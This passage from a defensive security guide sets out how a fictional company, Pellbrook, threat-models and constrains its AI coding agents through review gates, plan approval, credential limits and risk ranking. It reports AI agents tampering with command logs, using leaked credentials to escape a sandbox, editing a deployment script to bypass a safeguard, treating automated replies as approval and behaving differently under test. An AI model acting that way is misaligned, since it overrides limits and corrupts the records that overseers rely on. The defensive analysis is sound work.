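| Review by another copy of the same model | Not by itself | The copies may share errors |
| Capacity limits in the separate service | Yes | Agent C can't edit the service |
| The script that checks Terraform plans | Yes, for the cases it covers | It comes from the main branch |
| An engineer's approval | Yes, if the engineer reads the change | Agent C can't approve its own work |
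| The cloud provider's log | Yes | Agent C has no write access to it |

The exercise shows that nothing on the list prevents a loop of restarts. An alert about a failed server gives Agent C permission to restart that server. Each restart moves traffic to the remaining servers, which may overload them and raise new alerts. Those alerts give Agent C permission to restart the overloaded servers too. Pellbrook therefore has the service restart one server at a time and limit the total number of restarts per hour across all alerts and all copies. The limit also helps if Agent C has misdiagnosed the fault.

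Four kinds of control tend to still work after the fourth step. The most reliable is to withhold credentials, but an agent with internet access may find other people's. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Pellbrook has to restrict where its agents can connect, and also find and revoke its own leaked credentials.

Review stays independent if the agent can't choose the reviewer, approve its own change or supply the only account of what the change does. An agent could still write a misleading change that the reviewer accepts, so review works best when the operator also withholds credentials from the agent.

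An agent can falsify its transcript even when the transcript is stored outside its container. METR saw agents edit log files inside their own containers, which had no effect on the transcripts that OpenAI kept separately. However, about 7% of those transcripts contained false entries because the agents had tampered with the program that ran their commands, so the transcript recorded one command while the machine ran another. All the false entries that METR noticed were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two refer to different records. Pellbrook should still rely on logs from the systems that an agent changes, such as GitHub and the cloud provider, and use the agent's transcript only to help explain them.

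Finally, the agent must not be able to change its own restrictions. After the breach, OpenAI added controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. At Pellbrook, the restrictions are in the workflow files, AGENTS.md, the plan-checking script, the table that assigns permissions to alerts, and the branch protection settings. An agent may propose a change to any of these on a branch, but its current run must use the approved version. The approval rule for AGENTS.md should also cover the others.

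### How much attention misalignment deserves now

Practitioners can reasonably disagree about whether a company like Pellbrook should spend time on misaligned agents while it still has ordinary weaknesses to fix.

Those who would include agents that pursue their own goals in every threat model cite incidents with real victims. Agents built on models from two companies have exceeded explicit limits and reached outside organisations, with no attacker to block or malicious text to filter. More capable models are also harder to contain. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox stopped them from posting to GitHub, while the newer one found a way out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A company that waits for a confirmed case in its own industry may by then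 have given its agents permissions that are difficult to take back. The worst-case exercise also takes little work once the company has a map.

People who would put ordinary failures first can reply that the most serious cases happened under unusual conditions, in which the developers or testers had removed safeguards and asked the agents to attack something. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production prompt and the program around its coding agent cut the agent's tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier rate. Willison calls the AISI result "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the disabled classifiers.

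Familiar failures also contributed to the Hugging Face attack. The agents shared one credential, and other people had left working tokens in public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The losses at Cline, Trivy, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS came from stolen credentials or excessive permissions, and preventing them did not require a theory of misalignment.

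The second position has the better argument about what to fix first. A poisoned cache or an overpowered role is dangerous whether the cause of harm is an attack, a mistake or a misaligned agent, and outsiders are already exploiting such weaknesses. But that doesn't justify leaving misaligned agents out of the threat model. OpenAI's agents got around its block on direct internet access through previously unknown flaws. The production safeguards that OpenAI tested are part of its own product, so an agent that Pellbrook runs in a workflow with its own prompt may not have them.

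Pellbrook should therefore cut the link between the cache and the nightly release before it takes any measures specific to misalignment. It should also run the worst-case exercise once for each agent now, to find controls that depend on the agent's cooperation. Examples include a reviewer built on the same model and a rule that exists only in AGENTS.md. If Pellbrook ever lets an agent merge or deploy its own changes without a person's approval, it should repeat the exercise first, because it would be removing the engineer's approval, a control that works even if the agent doesn't cooperate.

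## Review and approval before merge and deployment

In Pellbrook's worst-case exercise, the engineer's approval remained an effective safeguard, provided the engineer reads the change. The approval also has to come before the agent's scripts run with access to deployment credentials. Agent B's scripts used to run where the cloud deployment role was available as soon as the agent opened a pull request, so even a careful review the next morning would have been too late.

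A change passes through up to five gates before it reaches production. For each gate, Pellbrook has to decide who must not be able to let a change through and who must not be able to change the gate's rules.

| Gate | What follows when it opens | Who must not open it | Who must not edit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to run a workflow | Proposed code runs on a runner | The agent that wrote the code | Anyone except an administrator |
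| Required checks | The change counts as tested | The proposed code, or an agent's token | The author of the change under test |
| Code-owner review | The change counts as read | The agent, a copy of it, or the person who gave it the task | Anyone whose changes the owners review |
| Merge | The change joins the main branch | Any agent | Anyone except an administrator |
| Deployment approval | The change reaches the live service | The agent or the author of the change | Anyone with a change waiting |

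### Approval to run a workflow

GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats its own hosted agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor. By default, workflows don't start on Copilot's changes until a person approves the run. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises the approver to check for changes to workflow files, because a workflow may have access to secrets. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off the approval requirement to get test results sooner, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

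Pellbrook never had this gate for Agent B. Adding it would require a developer to approve a run after every push, often just to find out whether the tests pass. Pellbrook has already decided on a better solution, which is to move the Terraform preview into a separate job. The tests can then run at any hour with only a read-only token for public code, and a person has to approve only the preview. Agent B's token must not include permission to approve runs.

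### Required checks

A required check is a result, such as "tests passed", that GitHub must receive before it allows a merge. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any check in it. An agent with a broad enough token could therefore report a pass for tests that never ran. A branch rule can require a check to come from a particular GitHub App. This stops false reports from other sources, but not from an edited workflow, because the edited job reports through GitHub Actions as the original does.

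An edit can also switch off a test job without deleting it, by adding a condition that isn't met. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, GitHub skips such a job and reports success, even when the check is required. If a path or branch filter skips the whole workflow instead, the check stays pending and blocks the merge.

Companies on GitHub Enterprise Cloud can require a workflow across the organisation and pin it to a specific commit (GitHub, *Requiring Actions workflows with Repository Rules is now generally available*). Pellbrook is on a cheaper plan, so it has the pipeline's owners approve every workflow edit instead.

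Neither measure protects the tests, which Agent B must be able to edit when the product's intended behaviour changes. Pellbrook therefore adds a job that runs the main branch's existing tests against the new code and lists any failures for the reviewer. The job would have listed the original test as a failure when Agent B changed that test to expect late reminders.

### Code-owner review and the merge

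When a developer asks a hosted agent for a change, GitHub may record the agent as the author. The developer could then approve the change they requested, despite a rule against approving one's own pull request. GitHub prevents this for Copilot by not counting the requester's approval. Pellbrook should check whether Agent B's vendor does the same, and require two approvals if it doesn't. A review by another AI model shouldn't count as an approval, because a contributor can manipulate the model, and it may make the same errors as the author.

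An approval also has to apply to the latest version of the change. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless edit and then push a harmful one. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists one setting that cancels old approvals when new commits arrive and another that requires approval of the most recent push. Pellbrook should use both. It should also limit who can dismiss a reviewer's objection, an option GitHub added in July (*Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026).

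GitHub doesn't let Copilot approve or merge pull requests, or mark its own drafts as ready for review. Pellbrook applies the same limits to all its agents. It also turns off auto-merge for sensitive files, because that feature merges changes as soon as the conditions are met, without anyone checking them one last time.

Each ruleset can exempt people and apps by naming them on a bypass list. GitHub (2023) shows how to keep such exemptions narrow by layering two rulesets. In its example, a bot can bypass the status checks in one ruleset, but a second ruleset with an empty bypass list still stops the bot from deleting the branch or overwriting its history. Pellbrook puts its rules for sensitive files in a ruleset with an empty bypass list. To bypass those rules in an emergency, an administrator would have to edit the ruleset, and the audit log would record the edit.

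### Files that need a named owner

CODEOWNERS is a repository file that assigns paths to people or teams. If a branch rule requires code owner review, GitHub blocks a merge until an owner of the changed files approves it.

| Files | Owners at Pellbrook | What an unnoticed edit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows, and the scripts and actions they call | Pipeline team | Skip the tests or give new code a credential |
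| AGENTS.md and the agents' settings | Pipeline team | Steer later runs on runners and laptops |
| Terraform files, the plan-checking script and the table of alert permissions | Cloud team | Widen a role or delete a resource |
| Dependency manifests and lock files | Security lead and deputy | Bring in a malicious release |
| CODEOWNERS | Head of engineering and deputy | Remove the owners of all the files above |

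Each group has at least two named people, so nobody has to approve their own change, and no group contains a bot account.

The CODEOWNERS file needs an owner because a merged edit to it can change who must review later pull requests. GitHub reads the file from the target branch, so a pull request can't remove its own reviewers by editing it. When several lines match a changed file, GitHub uses the last one, so a broad line at the bottom can override every stricter line above it.

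Rulesets offer a stronger alternative. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes a rule that requires a set number of approvals from named teams for chosen files, and uses workflow files as its example. The rule is in the repository's settings, so permission to edit files isn't enough to change it. Pellbrook uses it for workflows and CODEOWNERS. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) announces an option to exclude certain files. Administrators should use exclusions sparingly, because excluding a deployment script would let it change without the approvals this rule requires.

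### Applying exactly the plan that someone reviewed

Terraform can save its list of proposed changes as a plan file. Hossen notes that this file includes the configuration behind the plan, and that applying it carries out the planned operations. If a job applies the configuration without the saved file, Terraform creates a new plan, which may differ from the reviewed one if somebody has since merged another change or altered the cloud account.

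Pellbrook had intended to ask for deployment approval before its deployment job made the final plan, so the engineer would have approved a plan that did not exist yet. The new order is:

1. After the merge, a planning job with a read-only cloud role makes a plan from the merged commit and saves it.
2. The checking script tests the plan against Pellbrook's rules.
3. An engineer who didn't write the change reads the plan and approves the deployment.
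4. The deployment job confirms that the file is the approved one and applies it without planning again.

If Terraform's state has changed since planning, Terraform rejects the saved plan and the process starts again. It may not detect a change made by hand in the cloud account, so Pellbrook's plans expire after an hour. A plan file can also contain passwords in plain text. Pellbrook's repository is public, and anyone signed in to GitHub can download files that a public workflow stores there, so the plan has to go into private storage.

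During planning, Terraform runs plugins called providers to communicate with cloud services, as well as any program that the configuration starts. A pull request can add a new provider, whose code would then run with the planning job's credentials. Pellbrook therefore allows only a fixed list of providers and plans an unmerged change only after a person has approved it.

#### A rule against deleting databases

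In full, the checking script's database rule for Agent C is:

> A Terraform plan must be rejected if it deletes or replaces a database, removes the database's backups or stops Terraform from tracking the database, even if the pull request has been approved.

The script reads a machine-readable version of the plan, which lists the actions for each resource. A replacement appears there as a deletion and a creation, so searching for deletions also finds replacements. An engineer can easily miss a replacement because the edit that causes it may look minor. Turning on encryption for an existing database, for example, can make Terraform delete it and create an empty one.

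Pellbrook also denies the deployment role permission to delete databases, in case the script has a bug. Anyone who needs to delete a database has to activate a separate role. Terraform has a setting that blocks deletion, but it is in the files that Agent C edits, so it protects against accidents and not against a misaligned agent.

The rule doesn't cover the database script in the newest package, which could delete every appointment without appearing in a Terraform plan. Pellbrook therefore runs the script under a database account that can't delete tables or appointments. If an update has to delete data, a person approves the deletion separately and makes a backup first.

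Rolling back to an earlier version restores the configuration but not deleted data. If an engineer reverts the Terraform files and applies them, Terraform creates an empty database with the right name, size and access rules. Only a backup can restore the appointments, and the clinics lose anything they entered after it was made.

### What an approval covers

The scripts and Terraform files that a deployment workflow runs can change while the workflow itself stays the same, as Hossen's count of commits showed. An engineer who approves the workflow may therefore not have approved what it does.

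In one demonstration, Hossen took the files of a public project with an approved deployment workflow and added a few lines to a Terraform module that the workflow uses. The lines gave a cloud role write access to a storage bucket it could previously only read. A check on the workflow file still passed. A review rule that covers only the workflow would also miss this kind of change, which is why Pellbrook's table of owners includes the scripts and actions that workflows call.

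The fix is to tie the approval to everything that will run. The simplest way is to approve a specific commit, since its identifier covers every file in the repository, and have the job fetch that commit. A job that fetches "main" instead will include any changes merged since the approval. Agent C's redeployment service has the same flaw. If the service redeploys the main branch, it can deploy a change that someone has merged but nobody has approved for deployment. It should redeploy the last commit that passed the deployment gate.

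An approval tied to a commit ends at the next commit, so it doesn't work for permission that should last for weeks, such as letting an agent repeat a deployment command. For these cases, Hossen proposes tying the approval to a digest, or fingerprint, of only the files that the run is configured to read. The approval is sound if it covers all of those files, because a change to an uncovered file could let unapproved content run. It is exact if it also covers no other files, so that unrelated edits don't trigger new requests for approval. In the history Hossen studied, an exact approval would have needed renewal after 542 of 5,251 commits, or about one in ten.

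Deciding which files belong in A is difficult. Hossen recommends that the gate calculate the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can check, such as Terraform's plan file or a reviewed list in the repository. Covering whole folders is easier, but in two of the three multi-file cases Hossen gave to agents, one necessary file was outside the main folders.

This method covers only files in the repository. At Pellbrook, someone could publish a package between the approval and the deployment, and the package's database script would run without approval. The deployment approval therefore has to record the package's version and checksum as well as the commit. Pinned actions and lock files serve the same purpose for other external code.

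### How much review these changes received

Soualhi and Suleiman studied 26,999 merged pull requests from two datasets, all created in June and July 2025 in public repositories with more than 100 stars. Agents wrote 24,425 of them and people wrote the rest. The researchers called a merge silent if nobody except the author had commented on the pull request or reviewed it.

Among agent pull requests that changed both application code and infrastructure, 43.1% merged silently, without review, in one dataset and 56.2% in the other. The rate for comparable human pull requests was 19.0%. The median time to merge for the unreviewed agent pull requests was 26 minutes in the first dataset and just under 31 minutes in the second. For reviewed ones, the medians were 49.8 and 15.6 hours.

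These percentages come from 687 agent pull requests in the first dataset, 80 in the second and 79 human pull requests, far fewer than the headline total suggests. The researchers matched each one with a similar pull request that changed only application code, using features such as the language and the number of application files. This is a matched observational study, although they call it causal. Maintainers may have reviewed the harder changes, for example, so the long delays don't show how much time review itself added. A silent merge doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since someone may have read it without commenting. The agents are also more than a year old.

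The two datasets give conflicting results on whether infrastructure attracts more attention. In the larger one, the silent share fell from 47.2% to 43.1% when an agent's change included infrastructure. In the smaller one, it rose from 42.5% to 56.2%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pellbrook can't assume that reviewers will take extra care with an infrastructure file unless a rule requires it.

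Reviewers seem slightly more cautious about agents' CI/CD changes than about their other work. Ghaleb found that 67.77% of agent pull requests with CI/CD changes were merged (1,615 of 2,383), compared with 71.80% of those without (22,399 of 31,197). But Copilot's pull requests were merged almost 18 percentage points more often when they included CI/CD changes, while Codex's were merged about 6 points less often. Workflow runs succeeded at nearly the same rate with CI/CD changes (75.59%) as without (74.87%).

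Ghaleb suggests that most CI/CD changes may not need extra scrutiny, whereas Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring a code owner's approval and disabling auto-merge for workflow and infrastructure files. Soualhi and Suleiman's advice suits Pellbrook better because a workflow can run successfully even when it gives a credential to the wrong step. The extra work is also limited, because only about one in ten merged agent pull requests in their data changed any infrastructure.

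### When reviewers can't keep up

Requiring human review doesn't guarantee careful reading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their merged pull requests with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

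| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This suggests that reviewers handled most of the extra work by approving more changes without discussion. The figures don't measure attention directly, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

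The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work stayed flat. This might mean that the skipped reviews would have caught little, or that the company chose sensibly which changes to exempt from review. But reverts are a poor measure of security, because developers don't revert flaws they haven't noticed. He et al. similarly say they found no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out hidden harm. Their evidence comes from one company that was unusually keen on AI.

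Human review is still worth requiring where a mistake could expose a credential or destroy data. A person stopped the malicious pull request in the AISI test. But Pellbrook has to protect its reviewers' time. It limits Agent B to five open pull requests, so unfinished work waits with the agent instead of building up in the review queue. It also asks for small changes and keeps infrastructure edits separate where possible.

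### Changes that can skip human review

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can go without human review, but don't say which ones are safe. Pellbrook exempts a change only if a check that the author can't edit fully establishes that it is correct. Two kinds qualify:

- **Formatting.** A job runs the approved formatter on the main branch's files and gets exactly the proposed result.
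- **Generated files.** A job generates the files again from approved sources and finds that every byte matches.

Spelling corrections in the user manual are a reasonable third exemption when they come from Pellbrook's own developers or Agent B, though no check can prove them correct. The exemption applies only if no job runs the manual and no agent loads it as instructions. An agent might still read a false statement in the manual, and Pellbrook accepts this small risk.

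At the deployment gate, Agent C can restart servers within its limits and redeploy the last approved version without a new approval. The redeployment must use the same package and make no Terraform changes.

Even a small change can be dangerous. In Hossen's other demonstration, a one-line edit removed a required human approval. Changes to tests and routine library updates also need review, because test changes can hide a bug and library updates bring in outside code. A company with easily reversible deployments and no sensitive data might exempt minor application fixes that pass their tests. Pellbrook doesn't, because it can't recall software that clinics have already installed.

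A small merging service decides whether a change is exempt from ordinary approval. It looks at the changed files and ignores the agent's description and labels. The service is on the bypass list for ordinary approvals only, so the ruleset for workflows, infrastructure and other sensitive files still applies to it.

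## Rating the threats and matching controls to them

Pellbrook can't adopt every control at once, so it must decide which threats to address first. It can rank them by ordinal scores, by expected annual loss or by the worst consequence each source could cause. It tries these methods on two threats as they stood when it drew its map, before it changed anything. In one, an outsider steers Agent A and clinics install altered software. In the other, Agent C deletes the live database by mistake. All of Pellbrook's frequencies, probabilities and dollar amounts are invented.

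### Ordinal scores

An ordinal score combines an ordered band for likelihood with one for harm. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) numbers its bands from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplies likelihood by harm. A product of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high.

Pellbrook defines high likelihood as at least once a year and low as less than once in four years. It rates harm as medium from $100,000 and high from $1 million. It expects the attack through Agent A about once a year at a cost of $400,000, which scores 3 × 2 = 6, or high. It expects Agent C's deletion about once in five years at a cost of $2 million, which scores 1 × 3 = 3, or medium. Both threats cost $400,000 a year on average, despite their different ratings. If the attack cost only $100,000, it would still score 6 and rank above the deletion, although its average annual cost would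 be a quarter of the deletion's.

A risk matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox (2008) calls range compression. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, he finds that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can rank threats worse than chance when frequent threats tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as with Pellbrook's two threats.

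Numbers on an ordinal scale show only an order, so multiplying them doesn't produce a meaningful amount. Wolters Kluwer criticises a risk matrix from the UK's aviation regulator because its scores make a "remote" and "hazardous" event look twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one. The protocol study avoids this mistake by using the product only to look up a category. Ordinal scores are adequate for sorting a long list in a first meeting, but Pellbrook shouldn't use them to choose between two expensive controls.

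### Expected annual loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often something starts a chain of events by the probability that the whole chain occurs and by the resulting harm.

| | Outsider steers Agent A | Agent C deletes the database |
|---|---|---|
| Starting events a year | 10 attempts | 2,000 tasks |
| Chance that each ends in harm | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
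| Cost each time | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Expected annual loss | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Effect of a control | Removing the shell cuts the chance to 1% | A gate before deployment catches 80% of deletions |
| Expected loss with the control | $40,000 | $80,000 |

The average losses are equal, but Agent C's would be rarer and larger, which matters to a small company. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack through Agent A in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance of at least one deletion by Agent C is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%, but a single deletion could cost $2 million. If Pellbrook could survive a $400,000 loss but not a $2 million one, it should treat the deletion as the more serious threat.

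The result also depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. Pellbrook could check the 10% success rate against a test by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI reports that the estimated success rate over 15 injection attempts per scenario was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. But Khan's disguised request to Claude Opus 4.5 worked every time. The number of attempts is just as uncertain, because an attacker's agent can open far more than ten issues a year.

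Pellbrook therefore changes one input at a time by a factor of ten. Each cell gives the expected annual loss without and with the control.

| Changed input | Agent A | Agent C | Larger loss with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000, then $40,000 | $400,000, then $80,000 | Agent C |
| 100 attempts on Agent A | $4 million, then $400,000 | $400,000, then $80,000 | Agent A |
| 1 attempt on Agent A | $40,000, then $4,000 | $400,000, then $80,000 | Agent C |
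| Deletion in 1 of 100,000 tasks | $400,000, then $40,000 | $40,000, then $8,000 | Agent A |

A control may still be worth adopting when the ranking changes. Even in the lowest estimates, removing the shell saves $36,000 a year and the gate saves $32,000. If each control costs less than that to run, Pellbrook can adopt both without settling which threat is larger.

The formula becomes less realistic when the number of attempts is high. With 100 attempts, it predicts ten successful attacks a year, but Pellbrook would presumably close the path after the first one it noticed. Murray and colleagues use a range for each input and run simulations to get a distribution of losses. They acknowledge that data on harm from AI systems are scarce, so they rely partly on expert judgement. They argue for using numbers anyway because people can check them later. A rating of "medium" is hard to prove wrong,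 but if Pellbrook forecasts one successful attack a year and sees none in three years, it has a reason to revise the estimate.

### Ranking a misaligned agent by its worst reachable consequence

Pellbrook has no defensible frequency for a misaligned agent. Several measurements exist, but they differ too much to support a forecast.

OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its own coding tasks and used a monitor to flag behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra received 34 serious flags (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. Agent C could face the same situation.

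OpenAI's system card reports that in AISI's simulations of difficult cyber challenges, Astra took malicious actions outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

These rates aren't a sensible basis for forecasting Pellbrook's losses, because the tests didn't measure database deletions and AISI's tasks were unlike Agent C's. If Pellbrook applied them to Agent C's 2,000 tasks anyway and assumed that each event cost $2 million, the expected annual loss would be about $2.5 million at 0.063%, $16 million at 0.4% and $481 million at 12%.

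Even the ranking of the models depends on the test. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts the share of runs with a completed attack at 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5.

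Counts of real incidents don't provide a usable rate either. AISI found the 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 10 of 122 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that one Mythos 5 agent accounted for most of these actions, and describes the split between the two models as "a count, not a rate".

The most reassuring figures come from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that tens of millions of monitored runs over five months produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level outside such tests. But these counts exclude anything the monitoring missed, and the agents worked under OpenAI's safeguards. Low rates in tests are also weak evidence, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a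 test. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found that its output mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting.

Pellbrook ranks misaligned agents by what each one can reach, because it knows much more about that than about the numbers needed to estimate the risk. A supporter of Murray and colleagues' method could suggest using a very wide range, but Astra's results alone span a factor of more than 400, so the range would include both a negligible risk and one that could bankrupt the company.

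| Agent | Worst result on the original map | Worst result after Pellbrook's changes | If a person also approves a harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clinics install altered software, and the live service is exposed | False comments and a capped model bill | Agent B's merged fix follows a false diagnosis |
| B | Its scripts take over the live service before review | Five useless pull requests in the queue | Clinics install software with a hidden flaw |
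| C | It deletes the patients' appointments | Bookings slow down during repeated restarts | A network change exposes patients' health details |

This method is least helpful when many threats share the same worst result. On the original map, all three agents could reach the cloud deployment role, so the method couldn't rank them. It can also lead a company to spend heavily on a path that hardly anyone would take. After Pellbrook's changes, Agent C ranks first because it alone can disrupt the clinics without approval. Agent B ranks second because a mistaken approval could put its code into every clinic.

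### Why the benefits of controls don't multiply

Two reviewers may share each other's errors, just as a reviewing agent may share the author's. If each misses 20% of harmful changes, both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% when their mistakes are independent, but 20% when they miss the same changes. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Pellbrook's gate for Agent C misses 20% of deletions, which leaves an expected loss of $80,000 a year. Adding a second reviewer with the same average miss rate could reduce the loss to $16,000 or leave it unchanged, depending on how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one catches. If the second reviewer misses 70% of the deletions that got past the first, 14% of all deletions get through.

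In defence tests by Isbarov and colleagues, two of nine attacks got past all three controls, whereas multiplying the controls' separate failure rates would predict about one. The billing attack, which none of the controls was designed to stop, was one of the two.

A control's benefit can also depend on the model. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with and without a policy on when to ask for confirmation. The policy reduced the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. A company that measured the policy's effect on Sol and assumed it would be the same on Astra would overestimate the benefit.

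Pellbrook should therefore combine controls that fail for different reasons. A backup still works if both reviewers misread a plan, provided the deletion can't reach the backup. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the deletions reached the backups too.

The savings from controls on the same path also overlap. Once the nightly release stops restoring the shared cache, removing Agent A's shell saves much less than $360,000 a year, although it still protects against paths that Pellbrook has missed.

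### Which controls work against which sources

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* finds that most proposed defences rely on the model's judgement and address isolated threats. Pellbrook's table compares each control with all six threat sources. "Prevents" means the control closes at least one path on the map, though the source may have other paths.

| Control | Outsider | Contributor with write access | Thief with a credential | Compromised supplier | Agent's mistake | Misaligned agent |
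|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cache in the release job | Prevents: Agent A's altered library stays out | Prevents: altered cache entries stay out | No effect: a stolen publishing token needs no cache | Limits damage: code in another job can't spread this way | Prevents: a damaged entry can't enter a release | Prevents: Agent A can't reach the publishing token this way |
| Instruction files from the main branch only | Prevents: the reviewing agent ignores a stranger's file | Limits damage: an edit needs approval first | Limits damage: a pushed branch can't instruct agents | No effect: code can write the file during the job | No effect: the agent can misread approved guidance | Limits damage: unapproved edits can't steer later runs |
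| Pinned actions and locked libraries | No effect: an issue can steer an agent without them | No effect: a contributor can propose a new version | No effect: the credential works without them | Prevents: jobs reject moved tags and altered files | No effect: the mistake is the agent's own action | No effect: the agent can propose a new version |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limits damage: a steered agent can do less | Prevents: branch scripts no longer get the cloud role | Limits damage: the credential opens less and expires | Limits damage: code finds only that job's access | Prevents: a forbidden deletion fails | Limits damage: the agent may find other credentials |
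| Limits outside the agent: plan check, spending and restart caps | Limits damage: the model bill has a ceiling | Prevents: the check rejects database deletions | Limits damage: a stolen model key has a ceiling | Limits damage: a stolen model key has a ceiling | Prevents: the check rejects database deletions | Limits damage: the rules cover only known cases |
| Human approval before merge and deployment | Prevents harmful code, if the reviewer notices | Prevents harmful code, if a colleague notices | No effect: direct publishing skips review | No effect: a moved tag changes no reviewed file | Prevents a bad change, if the reviewer notices | Prevents a bad change, if the reviewer isn't misled |
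| Allowlist for outbound traffic | Limits damage: secrets can still leave through GitHub | Limits damage: secrets can still leave through GitHub | No effect: the credential has already left | Limits damage: it blocks the attacker's own server | No effect: deletions use an allowed address | Limits damage: fewer outside systems are in reach |
| GitHub's and the cloud provider's logs | Detects: entries may name only Agent A | Detects: entries name the developer | Detects: use from an unusual place stands out | Detects: a token used outside its job stands out | Detects: entries show what the agent deleted | Detects: entries don't depend on the agent's account |

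The table leaves out backups in a separate account because their effect is the same for every source. They limit the damage from deleted data but can't make leaked data secret again.

No control is rated "prevents" against a thief, because once someone has a valid credential, Pellbrook can only limit what it gives access to and notice its use quickly. Narrow credentials, outside limits and logs have some effect on all six sources, so every agent needs them. Pinning works against only one source, but it takes little enough effort to be worth adopting anyway.

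The entries for human approval assume that a person decides. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Pellbrook's gates must therefore wait for a decision recorded outside the agent.

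### A minimum set for each agent

The survey also grades coding agents by what a person still approves. At level 4, a person approves a finished result, such as a pull request. At level 5, people approve only the policies that govern the agent, and any exceptions. Agent B works at level 4. Agent C's restarts are closer to level 5 because an alert can trigger one without a person's approval, so the limits on restarts have to be in place beforehand.

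| Agent | Minimum set | Main threat that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A | No shell, a token for labels and comments only, its own capped model key, a release job without the shared cache, GitHub's logs | Misleading labels and comments |
| B | No cloud role in the test job, pinned actions and locked libraries, review by named owners, the main branch's tests run against its changes, a capped model key, GitHub's logs | A hidden flaw that a reviewer accepts |
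| C | Its own short-lived identity, no permission to delete, capacity and restart limits, the plan check, approval of the exact plan, a separate backup, the cloud provider's logs | A harmful change that breaks no rule and looks routine |

The job that comments on pull requests also needs four controls: no saved credentials in the checked-out folder, instruction files loaded from the main branch, no shell access, and a spending cap.

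Pellbrook adopts the controls roughly in order of cost, using its own invented estimates of the work:

1. **About two days.** It stops saving credentials where jobs don't need them. It also pins actions, narrows workflow tokens, caps the model keys, takes the shared cache out of the nightly release and removes the cloud role from the test job.
2. **About two weeks.** It assigns owners to sensitive files, gives Agent C its own identity, denies the deployment role permission to delete databases, and sets up and tests the separate backup.
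3. **About two months.** It builds the plan check, the approval of saved plans and the service that handles restarts and redeployments. It then adds outbound allowlists, starting with the nightly release.
4. **A continuing cost.** It removes Agent A's shell, so developers have to test bug reports themselves.

Cost alone shouldn't decide the order. If Pellbrook has no working backup, it should set one up first, because an accidental deletion could happen before the cheaper work is finished. It should also revoke Agent C's permission to deploy unreviewed branches until the new deployment controls are ready. If moving the nightly release off the shared cache takes longer than planned, Pellbrook can remove Agent A's shell access immediately.

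### Accepting the risk that remains

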